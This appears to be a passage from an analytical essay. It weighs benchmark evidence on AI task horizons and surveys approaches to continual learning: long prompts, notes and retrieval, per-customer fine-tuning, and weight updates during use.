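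Todd and Naam disagree less about the present than their titles suggest. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a two-year lag amounts to nearly seven doublings, or a hundredfold difference in task length. Naam's 133-fold gap corresponds to a lag of about 25 months. We would expect a gap that size if real work is a couple of years behind benchmarks and both are improving at the same rate. The important question is whether the lag is growing.

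OpenAI's figures give some support to the idea of a growing chasm. METR's trend implies that horizons grew about 3.9-fold from March to October. OpenAI's two bands imply that the 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold over the same period and that the 80% horizon hardly grew at all. At the 50% level, the slower growth would add about two months to the lag. Changes in what researchers delegated could easily produce a difference of that size, so this is weak evidence by itself. The slow growth at 80% would matter more if shorter tasks confirmed it, because employers need reliable work.

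The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence for Todd's side. Human judges score it, the projects are varied, and much of the work is visual or creative, yet the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in little more than a year. The improvement on Harvey's benchmark also supports Todd, as does METR's finding that designs for evaluations went from clearly below its standard to borderline in a year. If models were improving only on tasks that a program can grade, these scores should have stayed about the same.

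Todd also cites a benchmark from Redwood Research in which models and experts score more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Models' scores have moved steadily closer to the experts', and if the trend since 2023 continued, they would match in the first half of 2028. METR also found that models were still behind on philosophical arguments. But the Redwood benchmark rewards agreement with a particular group of experts, so a model could improve its score by learning what those experts tend to like, without getting better at finding a flaw they had all missed.

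His evidence on research taste has a different weakness, because it comes from a benchmark whose results a program can check quickly. In this benchmark, a model designs experiments to improve a number, such as a fine-tuned model's score on a task, and a model with better taste needs less computation to do so. Performance began to rise faster around the start of 2026. The benchmark measures a useful part of research, but choosing which problem a laboratory should spend the next two years on is much harder to score.

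Some of Todd's other examples measure adoption more than quality. He reports that about 20% of books in 2026 were more than a quarter AI-generated, and that such books earned about 10% of revenue. Readers are buying these books, but that doesn't show that a model can write a good novel, especially since people may have planned, selected and edited the books. The hedge-fund manager Ken Griffin called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January 2026, but four months later he said that agents were doing in hours or days what had taken highly qualified staff weeks or months. His later statement is an informed opinion from a former sceptic rather than a measurement.

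Todd expects the progress to continue for two reasons. Verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods should still work on hard-to-check tasks but take longer. Skills also carry over from tasks that are easier to check. He thinks four more years of current trends would probably make AI superhuman at many of these tasks. It could happen sooner if AI discovers more efficient ways to learn. He thinks discovering them is probably a verifiable task and might take as little as a year. Researchers can quickly check whether a method helps AI learn a new game from fewer attempts, but they would have to wait longer to find out whether it also helps AI learn from the slow, ambiguous results of running a company.

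All the benchmarks that support Todd's view involve work that may be hard for a computer to mark but that an expert can judge soon after it is finished. Developers can train models on such work using experts' scores. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have a stronger case for work that even an expert must wait to judge, such as a research programme or a company's strategy. No benchmark yet tracks how well models do such work, so we don't know whether, or how fast, they are improving at it.

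## Learning a job after deployment

Some paid work is hard to train for even though its results are easy to check, because much of what the worker needs to know exists only inside one organisation. A new accountant may already know bookkeeping and tax law, but still has to learn over the first six months that this firm books forklift repairs as maintenance, that one supplier always sends its credit notes late, and that the finance director wants a phone call before any payment to a certain subsidiary. None of this is on the web, and much of it isn't written down at the firm either. The accountant also has few examples to learn from, because six months include only six month-ends, two quarter-ends and perhaps no year-end.

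A model with fixed weights may start with more general accounting knowledge than any new employee. If the director corrects a forklift entry, the model can apply the correction while it stays in the prompt. Unless software saves the correction, the model will repeat the mistake in the next day's session. Job-specific knowledge like this can be very valuable, as METR's comparison of outside contractors with regular maintainers showed.

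*Continual learning* is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without the loss of earlier skills. Developers can try to achieve it by keeping the firm's history in the prompt, saving notes, or changing the model's weights.

### Long prompts

If the accountant's emails, ledger entries and conversations come to 30,000 tokens a day, a million-token prompt holds about 33 working days. Six months would take nearly four million tokens. The model has to store vectors for every token it may use later, so a longer prompt takes more memory.

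Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that supporting longer prompts was an engineering problem, not a research problem. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that people see models get worse as prompts become very long. Amodei replied that this can happen when developers train a model on shorter prompts than it later receives.

Test results suggest that a longer context helps some models and harms others. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 42 long tasks. With a context window of a million tokens, the model scored 5.8 points higher (out of 100) after two hours than with 200,000, and 4.4 points higher after twelve. It could also save files in both cases. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether models get better at an obscure board game. There, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage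 points higher when it condensed its history at 250,000 tokens than when it waited until its context was nearly full, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier condensing.

Even when the history fits in the prompt, the model still has to use it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six kinds of work, one of which resembles learning a firm's ledgers. In that task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic column names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher for using fewer.

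They ran each system once with its memory and once with a fresh start before every question, then calculated

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{memory}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{fresh}}}.$$

An agent that scores 0.40 from fresh starts and 0.55 with memory, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%. No system could reach 100%, because the first questions come before there is anything to remember. The best result was still low, an average gain of 25.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt.

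### Notes and retrieval

An agent can also write notes and read them before each task. With retrieval, software searches the saved text and adds only the most relevant passages to the prompt. Both methods can cover years of work using few resources, but the agent has to select what to save before it receives the tasks that will require it.

The table shows some of the results from Asawa and colleagues. Mem0 extracts and retrieves memories automatically, and ACE maintains a "playbook" that it updates after each problem.

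| Model | Method | Gain (%) | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4 | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notes | 18.2 | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Retrieval (Mem0) | 20.2 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Playbook (ACE) | 8.6 | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notes | 7.8 | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The gains they report support a weaker claim, since Mem0 matched the full history with GPT-5.4, and notes did slightly better than the full history with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of the differences are within the margin of error. With all the methods, agents often held on to early mistakes despite feedback, or kept using outdated facts. On a task about clinical studies that recorded their data in different ways, the top system learned almost nothing.

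In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed no model released after the spring, and newer models may do better. Newer models have already improved in Epoch AI's test with the board game. Epoch AI has a model play the game ten times, each of which would take an experienced person two to four hours, and counts the better of the last two scores. To measure learning, it compares this score with one from a run of only two playthroughs. In July, the extra practice made no measurable difference or lowered the score. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the 21 objectives with the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models achieved two or three more.

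An outside audit in July found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were filled with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. Epoch AI has since seen more capable models take better notes. But in tests up to September, giving models 18 playthroughs instead of ten had little further effect, whereas a firm would expect an accountant to keep improving after ten month-ends.

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, doubts that notes can ever replace practice. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes advice for the next, who has to play from that advice alone. He also describes how the coding agent Claude Code would undo an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. The accountant's notes could fail in the same way. The note "Book forklift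 repairs as maintenance" doesn't settle how to book a replacement engine, but knowing the reason for the rule might settle it.

The newsletter Interconnects replied that Patel's complaint concerns the software around the model more than the model's ability to learn. If that software kept better records and gave the model the right ones, in-context learning could look like rapid adaptation, which the newsletter expected by 2027. This seems plausible for the forklift rule, but less so for skills that people find hard to put into words, such as sensing that an invoice looks wrong.

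### Fine-tuning for each customer

A provider could fine-tune a separate adapter on each firm's records. Adapters are small, so storing them would be cheap even for thousands of customers. This method suits frequent, stable tasks. For example, a model could learn from ten thousand past invoices which account the firm uses for each kind of purchase. The method is much less suited to learning the rule from the phone call about the subsidiary, because the director may mention it only once.

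Training a model on a document can also teach it very little. In a 2025 experiment, Zweiger and colleagues asked a model with seven billion weights questions about passages it could not see. It answered 32.7% correctly before any training and 33.5% after training on the passages. The score rose to 47.0% when the model wrote out what followed from each passage before training, and reinforcement learning had taught it which kinds of rewriting helped. The form of the training text therefore matters a great deal, and a folder of company documents may need a lot of preparation. Someone also has to notice when the firm changes a rule and retrain the adapter.

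### Updating weights during use

The most direct way to imitate human learning would be to adjust the model's weights after each day's work. The main obstacle is forgetting. The same weights contribute to many skills, so an update that teaches the forklift rule can damage an unrelated skill.

One remedy is to keep mixing in examples of earlier tasks. Another, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, is to make important weights harder to change:

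$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2.$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the old value of a weight, and $F_i$ estimates how much the earlier tasks depend on it. If $F_i$ is 10 for one weight and 0.1 for another, changing the first adds a hundred times as much to the penalty as changing the second by the same amount. A larger $\lambda$ protects old skills more but makes new ones harder to learn.

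Lin and colleagues measured forgetting in a small language model in 2025. After full fine-tuning on new facts, the model's score on a set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. With LoRA, which trains far fewer weights, it still fell by 71%. They then gave the model a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots that it used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. The model learned the new facts equally well, and its score fell by only 11%. Losing that much with each batch of new facts would still be a problem for a system learning a job, but the result suggests that much of the forgetting is avoidable.

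Continual learning already looks useful in narrower systems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of data from Bosch, during which 25 product configurations entered production. The models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the old ones, and Bosch could not keep all its old sensor data for retraining. Continual-learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. These models predicted maintenance needs and had far fewer skills to lose than a language model has.

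Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The proposed cure builds on continual backprop, an algorithm that repeatedly resets a few of a network's least useful units. The main published experiments, from 2024, showed that the algorithm preserves a network's ability to learn new tasks, which is a different problem from remembering old ones.

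Even if they caused no forgetting, constant updates would make a model harder to supervise. A mistaken instruction could have lasting effects that nobody could find by reading a notes file. A safety test would cover only the weights as they were on the day of the test, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* warns that some alignment research assumes the weights stay fixed.

### Agents left to run for days and weeks

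A long run gives an agent more chances to succeed by luck, so a rising score does not prove that it is learning. *EdgeBench* separates learning from luck by comparing one continuous twelve-hour run of Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour attempts. Across 17 tasks, the continuous run averaged 43.0 and the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1. The agent had therefore learned something from its earlier work, without any change to its weights.

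Average scores over all 134 tasks in the benchmark closely followed

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}},$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the score the curve approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time taken to reach half of it, and $\beta$ sets how steep the curve is. Most of the improvement comes early. Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve, but only 0.4 points of that came in the last two hours. Newer models learn faster at the start. On 18 tasks where models began at about the same level, the improvement in the first two hours grew roughly eightfold between a model from September 2025 and one from April 2026.

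These tasks provide much more feedback than most jobs. In one of them, GPT-5.5 tried to reproduce the analysis of a gravitational-wave signal and submitted 224 versions for scoring in twelve hours. Only 27 improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. An accountant preparing annual accounts can't have 224 versions audited. The longest runs also lasted just three days.

In 2025, Anthropic tried a longer job by having Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office for about a month. The agent kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its prompt. It lost money, partly by selling goods for less than they cost. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent announced that it would end discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

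The shop did much better in a second phase, with newer models, better tools and a procedure for checking costs before quoting a price. Most of that improvement came from people changing the system between phases. A business might accept this, but it would need someone to notice each recurring mistake and design a fix.

### The case that this gap blocks the route

Patel thinks companies still hire people for work that models can nearly do because models lack continual learning. He rated models at five out of ten on tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, but a human editor keeps improving and after six months understands the channel and its audience. In June 2025 he estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

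Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* adds an argument based on how laboratories spend their money. They pay for training environments that teach models to use a browser or build a financial model in Excel. This effort is largely wasted if models will soon learn on the job, and if they won't, AI that can do most jobs is not close.

One reply is that an AI laboratory has to teach a skill only once and can then copy it to every instance. A training environment that costs $1 million comes to $10 per firm if 100,000 firms need the skill, but the full $1 million if only one does. Patel accepts this reply for common tools but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one workplace. He describes a biologist who had to judge whether dots on slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that training a model to classify images is easy. But a model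 trained on one biology laboratory's slides might not suit another's, and each job contains many small tasks like this one.

This is a good argument against automating whole jobs by listing their tasks in advance. The inference from laboratories' spending is weaker, since a company that expects on-the-job learning in five years still has products to sell before then. Training environments may also teach general working habits that help an agent learn a new workplace faster.

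Patel also thought it implausible that AI systems that lack a child's ability to learn would work out how to build it into machines. That objection is weaker since 2026, when AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics without learning on the job as people do. They might also find better learning methods that way.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in a November 2025 podcast episode (*Ilya Sutskever*) that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after 10,000 hours of practice, but will probably have a worse career than a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours. He thought laboratories make the problem worse by designing training environments with benchmarks in mind, which would explain why models score so well on benchmarks but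 still make baffling mistakes.

He still thought progress could continue, and he expected that a future system could be like a very capable 15-year-old who knows little and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that this kind of learning should be the field's main goal. They would judge an AI system by how quickly it learns new tasks and how wide a range it can learn. They also argue that people are not truly general, since even the best human chess player plays poorly by a computer's standards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had objected that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of any of these.

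Speed of learning is a better measure for the accountant's job than a list of skills. The argument for specialised systems is less convincing. It relies on a theorem that no learning method is best across all possible problems, but the jobs people do are a small set of related problems. Transfer is possible because they are related, so a broadly trained model could be the fastest learner.

### Comparing models with people

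By common estimates, a child has heard about 100 million words by the early teens. Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as many. The gap is similar in games. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay by the forum writer Yarrow, notes that AlphaStar first imitated 971,000 human games of StarCraft. At ten minutes each, that is 18.5 years of continuous play. AlphaStar then practiced against itself for far longer.

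These comparisons count a person's learning from birth, or from the first game, and leave out what evolution had already supplied. Amodei places pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between evolution and a human lifetime of learning. If he is right, only what a model learns from its prompt resembles what an employee learns in the first months of a job.

Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so easily, and why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. He thinks it explains less about mathematics and programming, which are too recent for people to have evolved to do them. He concludes that people have a better general way of learning than current models do. Evolution could have produced that too, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. The remaining dispute is whether more training of the current kind can produce an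 equally good learner.

For the accountant's job, the fairest comparison begins after the person has finished school and the model has finished training. Epoch AI's board game comes close to this comparison because it gives people and models the same rules and the same number of playthroughs. With the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models began to score above the median person on average, and occasionally as well as the best person. But a high final score can come from playing well at the start rather than from learning the game, and the measured gains from practice are still modest.

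### Whether in-context learning is enough

Amodei told Patel that pretraining, reinforcement learning and in-context learning might be enough for models to do most valuable work. His main example was programming, where a new engineer may need six months to understand a codebase that a model can read in its prompt. He said that unfamiliarity with the code was not among the main complaints about Claude Code. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the codebase is a written record of past work.

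Accounting falls somewhere in between. Ledgers, invoices and emails record much of what happened, and an agent could read years of them on its first day, which no employee could. It could also ask the director about the subsidiary. But the records often lack the reason for a decision, or any sign that somebody considered an alternative and rejected it.

Amodei thought there was a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two. He guessed that AI would match a video editor with six months' experience in one to three years, and was at least 95% confident that it would within ten. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, also of Anthropic, had predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In public tests, AI systems learn faster than they did a year ago, but the problem is not yet solved. In December 2025, Patel estimated that human-level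 learning would take another five to ten years, with useful partial versions along the way.

The results from Asawa and colleagues suggest that longer prompts alone will not be enough. Their sequences had at most 120 problems, and the best system usually had its whole history available, but it captured only about a quarter of the possible gain. More room in the prompt would not have fixed that, because the models needed to get better at identifying which parts of their experience still applied. Training before deployment might improve that skill, with no change to the weights afterward.
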